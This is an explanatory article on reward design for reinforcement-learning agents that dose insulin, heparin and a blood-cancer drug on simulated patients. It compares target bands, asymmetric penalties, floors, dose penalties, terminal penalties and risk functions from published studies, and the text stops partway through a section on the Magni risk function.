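# Reward shaping with safety thresholds and terminal penalties in reinforcement learning for medical dosing

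## What does a dosing agent learn from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Researchers have applied the method to drugs whose doses need repeated adjustment, including insulin, the blood thinners heparin and warfarin, and morphine for patients in intensive care.

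A dosing agent starts with no medical knowledge, so its reward has to reflect the clinical aims. If a dangerous dose raises the total reward, the agent will learn to give it. Designers therefore usually reward the agent for keeping a measurement such as blood glucose inside a target range and subtract something for readings outside it. They also subtract a very large amount, the terminal penalty, when the simulated patient reaches a state so bad that the simulation stops. Insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes is the best-studied case, largely because good simulators of the disease exist.

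### An insulin pump as a learning problem

In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so people with the disease have to take it. Many wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that gives a reading about every five minutes, and a pump that delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. When an algorithm uses the sensor's readings to set the pump, the system is called closed-loop, or an artificial pancreas. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained such an algorithm on simulated patients, and their design illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning.

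The *state* is the information the agent uses to make a decision. In the study by Fox and colleagues, it consists of the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. The *action* is the dose for the next five minutes, anywhere from zero to roughly what that patient would need for a normal meal. The pump delivers the dose, glucose changes, and five minutes later the agent receives a new reading and a *reward*, which is the negative of a danger score for that reading. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights over about 6,000 simulated days per patient. An *episode* is one run of treatment, from a starting state until a time limit or a terminal state. Fox and colleagues end an episode when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), whereas clinicians usually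 aim for 70 to 180.

The agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all rewards in the episode, with later ones counted less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and Fox and colleagues set it to 0.99. With one step every five minutes, a reward an hour away counts for about 89% as much as an immediate one, a reward four hours away for 62%, and a reward a day away for 6%. A horizon of several hours suits insulin because a dose brings almost no benefit at the next reading. Only the sum of rewards over the following hours reflects the good or harm the dose does.

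### Why dosing is hard to learn

Insulin from a pump works slowly. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review by Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), puts the onset of rapid-acting insulin at 10 to 15 minutes and its peak at one to two hours. *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes*, a 2017 study of adults on closed-loop pumps, estimated that the glucose-lowering effect peaked after 79 minutes. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes makes about fifteen more in that time, and when glucose drops it has to work out which of its doses were responsible. The sensor adds another delay because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which trails blood glucose by 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Coming of age*, a 2016 review of the artificial pancreas.

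Rapid-acting insulin also lasts three to five hours, according to the same review, so doses overlap. Suppose a patient's glucose is 250 mg/dL an hour after dinner. The agent gives a dose. The next few readings are still high, so it gives another, then another. Each dose looks reasonable given the latest reading, but together they are too much. Clinicians call this insulin stacking.

Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, traced the problem to the Markov assumption on which standard algorithms rely: that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A glucose reading by itself fails this test. A patient at 150 mg/dL with no active insulin and a patient at 150 with five units still working are heading for different places. Their remedy is to add to the state a running total of insulin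 still at work,

eₜ = λeₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁,

where a is the dose and λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the effect that survives each step. If λ is 0.95 per five-minute step, about 1.5 units of a 2-unit dose remain active after half an hour, and a second 2-unit dose brings the total to 3.5.

Basu and colleagues then trained agents with identical rewards but different states on one virtual patient. The agent that received only the current reading spent little time above the target band during training, but it did so by overdosing, and its episodes ended when glucose fell too low. An agent with a memory of its last fifteen doses and an agent with the running total earned similar returns, both much higher than the first agent's. Over ten evaluation episodes, though, the agent with the dose memory often overdosed after meals and drove glucose below the limit, while the agent with the running total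 never did. Because the reward stayed the same, these differences came from the information each agent had about earlier doses. Whatever the reward, an agent cannot learn to treat two situations differently if its state is the same in both. The experiment was small, with one patient, a noise-free sensor and doses of 0 to 5 units.

A dosing algorithm has a record of how much insulin the pump delivered, but not of how much reached the blood. Weiss (2023) notes in *Closed loop insulin delivery* that absorption varies with where the tube is inserted, skin temperature and the time since insertion. Weiss cites an experiment in pigs in which the peak insulin concentration differed by up to 25% between days, and the time to reach that peak by up to 50%. In the simulator that Fox and colleagues used, 13 variables describe the patient's true condition, but their agent receives a noisy glucose reading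 and the insulin record.

Meals make dosing harder because food raises glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it. Commercial systems therefore ask the user to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrates, which is why they are called "hybrid" closed loops. Fox and colleagues gave their agent no announcements, so it has to infer meals from rising glucose readings, and do so early, when a meal still looks much like a run of sensor errors. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues discuss a neural network built for meal detection that caught 83% of meals, after 26 minutes on average. About one in six of its detections was false, and an agent that doses for a meal nobody ate will cause low glucose an hour or two later.

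An agent that gives too much insulin cannot undo the mistake, because insulin only lowers glucose. The pump can only stop and wait while the earlier doses keep working. A patient's glucose can still read normal when the insulin already under the skin is enough to push it dangerously low, whatever the agent does next. Some experimental systems add a second hormone, glucagon, which raises glucose. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report good results from these systems, including very few episodes of low glucose in a year-long Dutch study, but the extra complexity and the need for stable glucagon preparations have held back wider use.

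### The therapeutic window and two kinds of harm

A drug's *therapeutic window* is the range of levels high enough to work and low enough not to cause serious harm. For some drugs the window is narrow, so small departures from it can cause serious complications. Insulin is one of these drugs, and its window also moves, so a dose that suits a large dinner could be fatal on an empty stomach. Designers of dosing agents therefore usually work with a measured effect of the drug rather than its concentration. For insulin, they use the *target range* of blood glucose, commonly 70 to 180 mg/dL. Readings below this range are *hypoglycemia*, and readings above it are *hyperglycemia*.

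Low and high glucose cause harm on very different timescales. Low glucose deprives the brain of fuel, and within minutes or hours it can lead from shakiness and confusion to seizure, coma or death. High glucose does most of its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, as Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa (2022) summarise in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*. But a severe lack of insulin can also cause ketoacidosis, an emergency in which acids build up in the blood. A reward that counted only time in range would treat an hour at 50 mg/dL the same as an hour at 250, because both are outside the target range.

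### The simulated patient

Dosing agents learn on simulated patients for two reasons. An untrained agent learning by trial and error could overdose a real person, and the process takes a great deal of time. The tests that Fox and colleagues ran after training covered 90,000 days for each method, nearly 250 years.

The standard simulator is UVA/Padova, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works. Differential equations track glucose and insulin as they move between compartments such as the gut, the blood, the liver, other tissues and the layer under the skin where the pump delivers insulin. A virtual patient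 is a set of values for the constants in those equations, such as insulin sensitivity and the speed of digestion. The full version has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The developers drew each patient's values at random from statistical distributions. For the 2008 version they had reliable distributions only for adults without diabetes, so they adjusted the averages to represent the disease. The simulator also models the pump and the sensor, including the sensor's errors, and the agent takes the place of the controller.

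Much academic work uses *Simglucose*, a free Python version of the 2008 model written by Xie (2018). It has 30 virtual patients, ten in each age group, and researchers can change the reward function with a few lines of code. Fox, Basu and Viroonluecha, each with colleagues, trained their agents on it, and *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* still used it in January 2026.

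The simulator's omissions matter when judging a policy's safety. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single meal only, and that simulations of several meals would not be realistic because a virtual patient's constants never change. In those versions, the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, according to the 2026 review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Yet Fox and colleagues tested their agents on ten-day runs with several meals a day, as a closed-loop controller would face in real use. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018), Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues added changes in insulin sensitivity within the day and the rise in glucose around dawn. The free version is built on the 2008 model, which predates these changes.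 UVA/Padova also doesn't model physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022), although exercise can shift glucose sharply.

Two further gaps in simulating low glucose bias safety results in opposite directions. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (2019) notes that the 2008 model underestimates hypoglycemia, so a policy tested on it may look safer than it is. The model's makers revised it in 2013, strengthening the effect of insulin at low glucose and adding the body's own glucagon response. On the other hand, the virtual patient in Fox and colleagues' experiments never eats in response to falling glucose. Most people would have juice or sugar, so some runs that end in disaster in simulation would end safely in real life. It is hard to say which error is larger. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026),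 in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a newer simulator in which the agent recommends both insulin and meals and the patient may not comply. They added a safety layer that orders carbohydrates when glucose drops below 60 mg/dL.

Good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, recommends simulation mainly for trying extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. There is still little human evidence on reinforcement learning for insulin. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a 16-week study of a dose-advice system in 15 adults, with no comparison group.

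### The parts of a dosing reward

A typical dosing reward has a *target band* where the reward is highest, *unequal penalties* outside the band, and a *terminal penalty* for reaching a state that ends the episode. The penalties are unequal because some deviations are more harmful than others. Kwon and colleagues, for instance, penalise lows more heavily because they are acutely dangerous. The terminal penalty makes the worst outcomes score below any ordinary bad reading, and it removes an incentive to end the episode early when every step has a negative reward.

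Not every reward has all three parts. The sample reward in Xie's documentation has no terminal penalty, and Basu and colleagues penalise the two sides equally. Fox and colleagues use smooth danger scores, which replace fixed steps with a curve, as do two 2026 papers, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* and *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*.

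| Reward | Target band (mg/dL) | Outside the band | Penalty at the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie, sample code | +1 at 70–180 | −2 below, −1 above | None |
| Basu and colleagues | +10 at 100–150 | −1 on either side, unless glucose is moving back | −100 below 70 or above 200 |
| Fox and colleagues | No fixed band; smooth danger score | Score rises faster on the low side | −100,000 below 10 or above 1,000 |
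| *The impact of temporal resampling* | Same type of score as Fox and colleagues | Same | −10,000 for ending early at extreme glucose |
| *Interpretable Language Model* | Aim of 70–180, with a smooth danger score | Score rises faster on the low side | −15,000 for a predicted reading of 39 or lower |

Raw reward values cannot be compared directly across rows. Multiplying every reward in a row by ten would not change the best policy, so a penalty of −100 can be severe in one design and trivial in another, depending on the size of the rewards and penalties at an ordinary step.

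Researchers, including Viroonluecha and colleagues, often use "reward shaping" loosely to mean any reward design that steers an agent towards the behaviour they want. In the strict sense, the term covers only added rewards that guide learning without changing which policy is best. This excludes most terminal penalties, because designers add them to change which policy is best.

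## How is a clinical target range turned into a reward?

A clinical target describes how a patient should fare over days or weeks, but an agent needs a score after every decision. Designers can usually take the thresholds from published guidance. The guidance contains no scores, so they have to choose the score for readings inside the thresholds and how it decreases outside them.

### Where the thresholds come from

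Until 2017, diabetes researchers reported time in target in too many different ways for readers to compare studies. An international consensus that year chose 70 to 180 mg/dL as the main range and 70 to 140 as a second range for occasional use, according to the review *Time in range*. A Japanese *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* gives the same main range. In 2019 an international panel added targets for the share of time a patient should spend in each zone. For most people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, it recommended more than 70% of the time in range, less than 4% below 70, less than 1% below 54, and less than 25% above 180. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, a study of children with type 1 diabetes, also lists a limit of 5% above 250. Only 13% of the children met the time-in-range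 target at the start of the study, and 26% met it a year later.

The thresholds also depend on the patient, so a reward function written for one group can train an agent to give the wrong doses to another. In pregnancy with type 1 diabetes, the range is 63 to 140 mg/dL. For frail patients, the panel asked for only half the time to be spent in range, but less than 1% of the time below 70. Intensive care units aim higher, at 140 to 180, to keep critically ill patients well away from hypoglycemia. A steady reading of 100 is excellent for a healthy adult with a pump but too low for someone who has just had heart surgery.

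Payment rules are a newer source. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, a proposal from the chronic-care company Altitude, took their thresholds from ACCESS, a programme that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, scheduled to begin in July 2026. ACCESS pays a clinic when at least half of its enrolled patients reach either a full control target or a minimum improvement. The minimum is a fall of 15 mmHg in systolic blood pressure, for example, or of one percentage point in HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. The proposed reward has three one-time bonuses:

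R = w_G (first meaningful improvement) + w_O (first intermediate milestone) + w_C (first sustained control) − cost of the action

The w's are weights. Singh and colleagues estimate that these bonuses would give an agent about 0.7 to 1.5 positive rewards per patient per year, compared with 0.2 if it earned a reward only for full control. More frequent rewards make it easier for the agent to learn which actions helped. They also argue that thresholds from a payer have a validity that a researcher's own guesses lack. But ACCESS has two tiers and the reward has three, so this argument doesn't cover the middle weight, which the researchers chose themselves.

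A bigger problem for drug dosing is that the formula has no term for lowering a reading too far. High blood pressure counts as controlled below 130/80, with no lower limit. A payer can leave the lower limit to a doctor's judgment, but a dosing agent is guided only by its reward. An insulin-dosing agent given only an upper limit on blood glucose would have nothing to stop it from overdosing.

### Yes or no, and steps

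The simplest reward gives a point for each reading in range and nothing otherwise:

r = 1 if 70 ≤ g ≤ 180, and 0 if not,

where g is the glucose reading. A sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, so the day's total, without discounting, is just time in range multiplied by 288. An agent that maximises this reward maximises the same measure that clinicians use.

A yes/no reward for being in range can still miss the clinical goal because it does not include the 2019 targets' limits on low glucose. Suppose one policy keeps a patient in range 76% of the time, with 10% below and 14% above, while another keeps the patient in range 74% of the time, with 2% below and 24% above. The first policy earns more reward, although the patient spends more than twice the recommended maximum time below 70 mg/dL. The second policy meets the targets for all three zones.

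A yes/no reward also gives the agent little guidance on how to bring glucose back into range. If glucose is 350 and a sensible dose lowers it to 250 over the next hour, the agent receives no reward for that hour, the same as if it had given no insulin. It is rewarded only once glucose falls to 180, which may not happen often early in training, when doses are nearly random.

Adding steps outside the range gives the agent some guidance. Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues (2024), in *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems*, trained an agent to choose the bolus, the larger dose of insulin that covers a meal. A separate program detects the meal, and the agent gets no information about how much the patient ate. Its reward depends on the highest and lowest glucose after the meal:

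| Highest glucose (mg/dL) | Reward | Lowest glucose (mg/dL) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–180 | +50 | 65–70 | −30 |
| 180–200 | +20 | 60–65 | −40 |
| 200–230 | +10 | 55–60 | −50 |
| 230–250 | −5 | 50–55 | −60 |
| 250–300 | −15 | 45–50 | −70 |
| 300 or more | −20 | Below 45 | −80 |

If glucose falls below 70, the reward depends only on the low side. Peaks up to 230 still earn some reward, because an agent that does not know the meal size would otherwise have to dose aggressively and risk a low.

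This design suits decisions made only a few times a day. The score covers a four-hour window, long enough for much of the dose's effect to show, so the agent does not have to work out which of many small doses caused a change. But the score does not account for duration, so five minutes at 64 lowers it as much as two hours at 64.

The step sizes are also odd. If the lowest reading after an otherwise perfect meal falls from 70 to 69, the reward drops by 80 points, from +50 to −30. A further fall from 69 to 44, which can turn a mild low into a medical emergency, lowers the reward by only another 50 points.

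### Plateaus, ramps and tents

Many designers replace some of the steps with slopes, so that the score changes gradually as glucose moves. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that adjusts the pump's background flow of insulin every five minutes. Its reward has a high plateau in the middle of the target range, a low one on either side, and ramps outside:

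| Glucose g (mg/dL) | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 30 | −1 |
| 30–70 | −0.6 − (70 − g)/100 |
| 70–90 | 0.1 |
| 90–140 | 1 |
| 140–180 | 0.1 |
| 180–300 | −0.4 − (g − 180)/200 |
| Above 300 | −1 |

The ramps reach the floor of −1 at exactly 30 and 300, so the reward doesn't jump there, but it does elsewhere. At 70 the reward drops from 0.1 to −0.6, and at 180 from 0.1 to −0.4. The largest jumps are inside the target range, at 90 and 140, where the reward changes by 0.9. An agent therefore loses more reward when the reading falls from 91 to 89 than when it falls from 71 to 69.

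Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, used ramps with no jumps at all. Their agent learned hourly insulin doses from the records of 5,228 intensive care patients, which explains the higher plateau:

| Glucose g (mg/dL) | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | −1 |
| 70–140 | 3g/175 − 2.2 |
| 140–180 | 0.2 |
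| 180–220 | 5.6 − 0.03g |
| 220 or more | −1 |

The reward is positive only between about 128 and 187. A reading of 100 scores −0.49, the same as a reading of 203.

Desman and colleagues put the low-side ramp above 70 and kept the score flat below it, whereas Zhu and colleagues kept the score flat from 90 down to 70 and started the ramp there. A ramp above 70 makes sense for insulin, since an agent cannot take back a dose and has to act before glucose becomes low. But with a flat score below 70, a mild low and a deadly one get the same reward.

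In the third design there is no plateau and no floor. Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, built an adviser that recommends an insulin dose, a snack or nothing once an hour. They point out that glucose researchers have no standard reward to draw on. Theirs has the shape of a tent, with a peak at 125:

| Glucose g (mg/dL) | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | −7 × (70 − g) |
| 70–180 | 100 × (1 − d/55), where d is the distance from 125 |
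| Above 180 | −2 × (g − 180) |

The agent's glucose score for an hour is summed over twelve predicted readings. Other terms cover the timing of meals and insulin, sleep, and repeated recommendations.

A tent-shaped reward adds a preference that isn't in the clinical target. Glucose readings of 125 and 170 mg/dL count equally toward the consensus target, but here 125 earns 100 points and 170 earns 18. The score changes by about 1.8 points per mg/dL inside the range and by 2 above 180, so crossing the upper threshold hardly changes the agent's incentive. The agent gains nearly as much from lowering glucose from 170 to 150 as from 200 to 180. If it uses insulin to get those gains, it also moves the patient closer to hypoglycemia.

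### One trace, three scores

To compare the designs, suppose a patient's hourly glucose readings are 150, 185, 240, 95, 66 and 48, as could happen after a meal and a correction dose that was too large. The table leaves out the other terms that two of the designs add to the glucose score.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | In range? | Zhu and colleagues | Desman and colleagues | Khamesian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
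| 150 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 54.5 |
| 185 | No | −0.43 | 0.05 | −10 |
| 240 | No | −0.70 | −1.00 | −120 |
| 95 | Yes | 1.00 | −0.57 | 45.5 |
| 66 | No | −0.64 | −1.00 | −28 |
| 48 | No | −0.82 | −1.00 | −154 |
| Total | 2 of 6 | −1.49 | −3.32 | −212 |

The columns use different units, so values can only be compared within a column. Of the six readings, 95 scores best under Zhu and colleagues' function, but Desman and colleagues' function penalizes it. Much of this difference arises because the two groups designed their functions for different patients.

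The last two readings, 48 and 66, fall on either side of the consensus threshold of 54, so they show how each design handles severity. Khamesian and colleagues' function penalises 48 more than five times as heavily as 66. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the difference is 0.18, a fifth of what the agent gains by moving from 145 to 135. Desman and colleagues' version gives 48, 66 and 240 the same penalty.

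None of the three glucose scores depends on whether glucose is rising or falling. In this trace, 95 is a bad sign because glucose has dropped 145 points in an hour and is still falling. The agent can learn this only from the penalties that follow, and how fast it learns depends on the discount factor. Zhu and colleagues set theirs to 0.9 per five-minute step, so a penalty an hour away counts for only 28% of its full size.

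### What flat stretches, jumps and floors do to learning

Many dosing agents learn by estimating values. For each state and possible dose, a neural network predicts the return. After a step, training compares the prediction with what the agent has just found out,

error = r + γ × (predicted return from the next state) − (predicted return from this state),

and adjusts the network to make the square of the error smaller. The shape of the reward affects this process through r.

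Where the reward function is flat, r is the same whether glucose rises or falls. The agent can still learn there from the predicted return of the next state, but only once it has learned how far that state is from a higher reward. That information spreads backwards from the edge of the flat region one step at a time, whereas a sloped reward provides it immediately.

A jump in the reward causes a different problem. If a patient's true glucose is 70 and the sensor is off by a few points either way, the reward function of Zhu and colleagues flips between 0.1 and −0.6 although the patient's condition has not changed. The network needs many samples to average out these flips, and meanwhile it carries the errors into its estimates for earlier states. Very large penalties make this worse because training squares the error, so an unexpected drop of 10 has a hundred times the weight of an unexpected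 drop of 1.

Zhu and colleagues compared four versions of their reward on an average virtual adult, with a pump that could also deliver glucagon. All four gave the same scores inside the target range. The first version used stepped penalties of −1 outside the range and −10 below 30 or above 300, and the trained agent kept glucose in range 75% of the time. When they shrank the penalties to −0.5 and −1, time in range rose to 88%. Replacing the steps with ramps that started at −0.5 on each side gave 86%, and changing the starting points to −0.6 on the low side and −0.4 on the high side gave 93%.

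Using ramps instead of steps made the result slightly worse on its own. The big gains came from limiting the size of the penalties and from the final adjustment of the ramps. Zhu and colleagues report a single score for each version, and reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between training runs, so the difference between 88% and 86% may be due to chance. They also don't report how often glucose went low in this comparison.

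Later designs also use small rewards. Desman and colleagues chose values between −1 and 0.2 to keep training stable, and Khamesian and colleagues divided their total reward by 1,000.

Another way to remove jumps is to replace them with a curve. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* started from a reward that gives up to 1 point per step and takes away 15 when glucose falls below 40. Its designers thought that the score between 40 and 70 was still too generous, so an agent might not react to a mild low until it became severe. They fitted a cubic spline to that stretch, a smooth curve made of third-degree polynomials, which falls from the normal reward at 70 to zero at 40. A simple curve of this kind is

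r = 3s² − 2s³, where s = (g − 40)/30.

It gives 1 at 70, 0.74 at 60, 0.26 at 50 and 0 at 40, with no sudden change of slope at either end.

The designers trained agents three times with each of three rewards: the original, a version that halved the score between 40 and 70, and the spline. Training was fastest and steadiest with the spline, which they attribute to smoother feedback for PPO, their training algorithm. But PPO never calculates the reward's slope, so any benefit must come from similar readings earning similar scores.

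This is weak evidence for the spline because the comparison only shows curves of total reward during training, and each agent was trained with a different reward function. Halving the score for low readings reduces the total even if the patient's glucose stays the same. The comparison does not include time in range or time below 70. The spline also keeps the biggest jump, from 0 to −15 at 40, and a reading of 45 still earns a small positive reward.

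### When a floor hides severity

A floor limits the size of the penalties, which helps training, but it also gives the worst readings the same penalty as less severe ones. Under Desman and colleagues' function, one hour at 35 receives a penalty of 1 point, and two hours at 68 receive a penalty of 2. All else being equal, an agent maximising this reward will choose the hour at 35, which could kill the patient, over two hours of a mild low.

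A ramped penalty can still favor one severe low over two mild ones if the ramp is not steep enough. Under Zhu and colleagues' function, the penalty is 0.95 for one reading of 35 and 1.24 in total for two readings of 68, so the agent would again receive a higher reward for the severe low. Under the uncapped function of Khamesian and colleagues, the penalty is 245 points for the reading of 35 and 28 in total for the two readings of 68.

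A deep low usually lasts longer than a shallow one, so an agent trained with a floor still has some incentive to avoid deep lows. But that incentive depends on how quickly the patient recovers, which has little to do with how dangerous the low is.

The learning algorithm cannot recover information that the reward leaves out. Desman and colleagues used a method that predicts the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average, partly to capture rare events such as hypoglycemia. But a glucose reading of 35 still receives a reward of −1, the same as a reading of 68. A terminal penalty or a smooth danger score can distinguish the two.

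### Penalising the dose itself

Desman and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the size of the dose:

r ← r − 0.001a²,

where a is the number of units of insulin given in that hour, up to a maximum of 10. They wanted to discourage large corrections that overshoot. Because of the square, doubling the dose quadruples the penalty. Two units cost 0.004, five cost 0.025 and ten cost 0.1. Giving ten units over two hours therefore costs half as much as giving them all at once.

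The dose penalty is small compared with the 1.2 points between the plateau and the floor, and it matters most where the glucose score is flat. Suppose glucose is 300 and a dose of ten units will bring it to 250 in the next hour. Both readings score −1, so the agent immediately loses 0.1 for giving the dose and benefits only later. With the discount factor of 0.67 per hour that Desman and colleagues used, spending an hour on the plateau instead of the floor three hours from now is worth 0.36, which more than offsets the penalty. A much larger dose penalty could teach the agent to leave very high glucose untreated.

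A dose penalty is a crude safeguard because it depends only on the amount of insulin. Ten units receive the same penalty at a glucose of 300 mg/dL, where the patient may need them, as at 90 mg/dL, where they could be fatal. The agent has to learn that difference from the glucose score.

### The same shapes with other drugs

Heparin prevents blood clots. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose using a blood test called the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), which measures how many seconds the blood takes to clot. Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford, in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, a 2016 study based on the records of 4,470 intensive care patients, used a target of 60 to 100 seconds. They built the reward from two S-shaped curves, one for each threshold:

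r = 2/(1 + e^−(aPTT − 60)) − 2/(1 + e^−(aPTT − 100)) − 1

This smooth formula works almost like a yes/no reward, because nearly all of the change happens within about five seconds of a threshold. It gives −0.99 at 55 seconds, 0 at 60 and +0.99 at 65. A clotting time of 110 seconds and one of 200 both score −1, although the higher value means a much greater risk of bleeding. The formula also penalizes blood equally for clotting too fast or too slowly, whatever the patient's own risks of clotting and bleeding.

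Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, argue that a reward based on clotting time alone can't capture everything doctors consider when they prescribe heparin. Guidelines differ for patients with a clot in a vein and patients with coronary artery disease, and doctors also take other illnesses and medicines into account. Lim and Lee therefore used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain doctors' recorded doses. This avoids hand-written thresholds but assumes that the recorded doses were good. Lim and Lee still used clotting time to show that their method worked.

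Cancer drugs often require several targets at once. Givinostat is an experimental treatment for polycythemia vera, a chronic blood cancer in which the body makes too many blood cells. It lowers the counts, but too much of it lowers them dangerously. De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies*, trained an agent on simulated patients to choose the daily dose for each 28-day cycle. They took their thresholds from the plan for a clinical trial of the drug:

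| Blood count | Target | Severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Platelets (billion per litre) | 150–400 | Below 75 |
| White blood cells (billion per litre) | 4–10 | Below 3 |
| Hematocrit (red cells' share of blood volume) | Below 45% | None defined |

If platelets or white cells are in the severe range at the end of a cycle, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is the sum of three scores, one for each count:

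score = 10 × (level at the end of the cycle) + 7 × (share of days in range) + 5 × (trend)

Each part in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so a perfect cycle earns 66 points. The level part is highest well inside the target range, drops to about half at its edge and declines gradually beyond it. The share of days in range is a yes/no reward averaged over the cycle. The trend part is higher when counts are stable inside the range or, if outside it, are moving back. The three glucose scores don't account for this direction of change. De Carlo and colleagues gave the level part the greatest weight because doctors adjust the dose according to the counts at the end of a cycle.

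Adding the scores lets a good result for one count make up for a mediocre result for another. The zero rule prevents this when toxicity is severe. If platelets and hematocrit stay well inside their targets for the whole cycle, the agent earns nearly 44 points for them, but it loses all of those points if white cells end the cycle at 2.9 instead of 3.1. Since every other outcome earns something, zero works as a penalty even though the formula contains no negative numbers.

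The penalty is the same for any platelet count below 75, so a count of 74 is penalized as much as one of 20. It applies only to the count at the end of the cycle. If platelets fall below 75 in the second week and recover by day 28, the agent loses some points for the days out of range but keeps most of its reward.

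## How much worse should a low reading count than a high one?

Any reward that penalises readings on both sides of the target range sets an *exchange rate*: how much high glucose an agent will accept to avoid a unit of low glucose. If an hour at 60 mg/dL costs three times as much reward as an hour at 200, the agent will allow up to three extra hours at 200 to prevent one at 60. Few designers state the rate they chose, but it follows from the reward function:

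exchange rate = (best reward − reward at the low reading) / (best reward − reward at the high reading)

Both differences start from the best available reward, not from zero, because adding the same constant to every reward in an episode of fixed length does not change which policy is best. Xie's sample reward gives +1 for a reading in range, −1 for a high and −2 for a low. A low therefore scores 3 points below a reading in range and a high scores 2 below, so the ratio is 1.5, rather than the 2 obtained by comparing the penalties alone.

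### The clinical case for asymmetry

Patek, Breton and colleagues point out that a reading 40 mg/dL below 110 carries a significant risk of hypoglycemia, while one 40 above causes no major concern. *A closed-loop artificial pancreas based on risk management* (2011) lists two reasons for a controller to be cautious when what will happen next is uncertain: lows carry a different risk from highs, and a pump that delivers only insulin cannot reverse a dose.

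Fox and colleagues also had a practical reason to penalize low readings more than high ones. Their agent has to infer when the patient has eaten, so it can easily give a large dose for a meal the patient never ate. They tried rewarding time in range and closeness to a target value, but chose an asymmetric risk score because it led to less hypoglycemia.

These arguments support penalizing low readings more than high ones, but they don't establish how much more. Low glucose brings an immediate risk of disaster, while an hour at 250 mg/dL adds a little to damage that may appear in twenty years. No virtual patient develops kidney disease during a ten-day episode, so the penalty for high glucose stands in for harm that the simulation never produces, and designers have to choose its size by judgment.

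### The Kovatchev risk function

The best-known danger score dates from 1997, when Boris Kovatchev and colleagues published a way to even out the glucose scale. Readings below the target range can fall only about 50 mg/dL, from 70 to 20, while readings above it can climb more than 400, from 180 to 600. Kovatchev's group therefore transformed each reading g with a logarithm, which stretches the low end and compresses the high end:

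f(g) = γ × ((ln g)^α − β)

Three conditions fix the three constants:

- f(70) = −f(180), so the two edges of the target range are equally far from zero.
- f(20) = −f(600), so the two ends of the scale are as well.
- f(600) = √10, which sets the units.

The first two conditions require (ln 70)^α + (ln 180)^α and (ln 20)^α + (ln 600)^α to equal the same number, 2β. That happens at α = 1.084, which makes β = 5.381, and the third condition then gives γ = 1.509. Squaring f and multiplying by 10 produces a score that runs from 0 to 100:

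r = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381))²

The score is zero at 112.5 mg/dL and rises faster below that level than above it. Of the two readings in Patek and colleagues' example, 70 mg/dL scores 7.8 and 150 mg/dL scores 2.9. Researchers often average the two branches separately, as a low blood glucose index and a high blood glucose index, both of which Viroonluecha and colleagues define. Reporting both is useful because a single average can improve while the lows get worse.

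The function corrects for distance in mg/dL, but it does not give hypoglycemia more weight overall. It is built to give the bottom and top of the target range the same score. A reading of 250 mg/dL counts as worse than a reading of 54, the level below which clinicians call glucose very low.

### The Magni function

Fox and colleagues used a steeper version of the danger score, taken from *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, 2007). That paper tested a conventional controller, which predicts glucose with a mathematical model, on 100 virtual patients. It used the danger score only to grade the results. The controller minimised a symmetric squared distance from a set point of 112 mg/dL.

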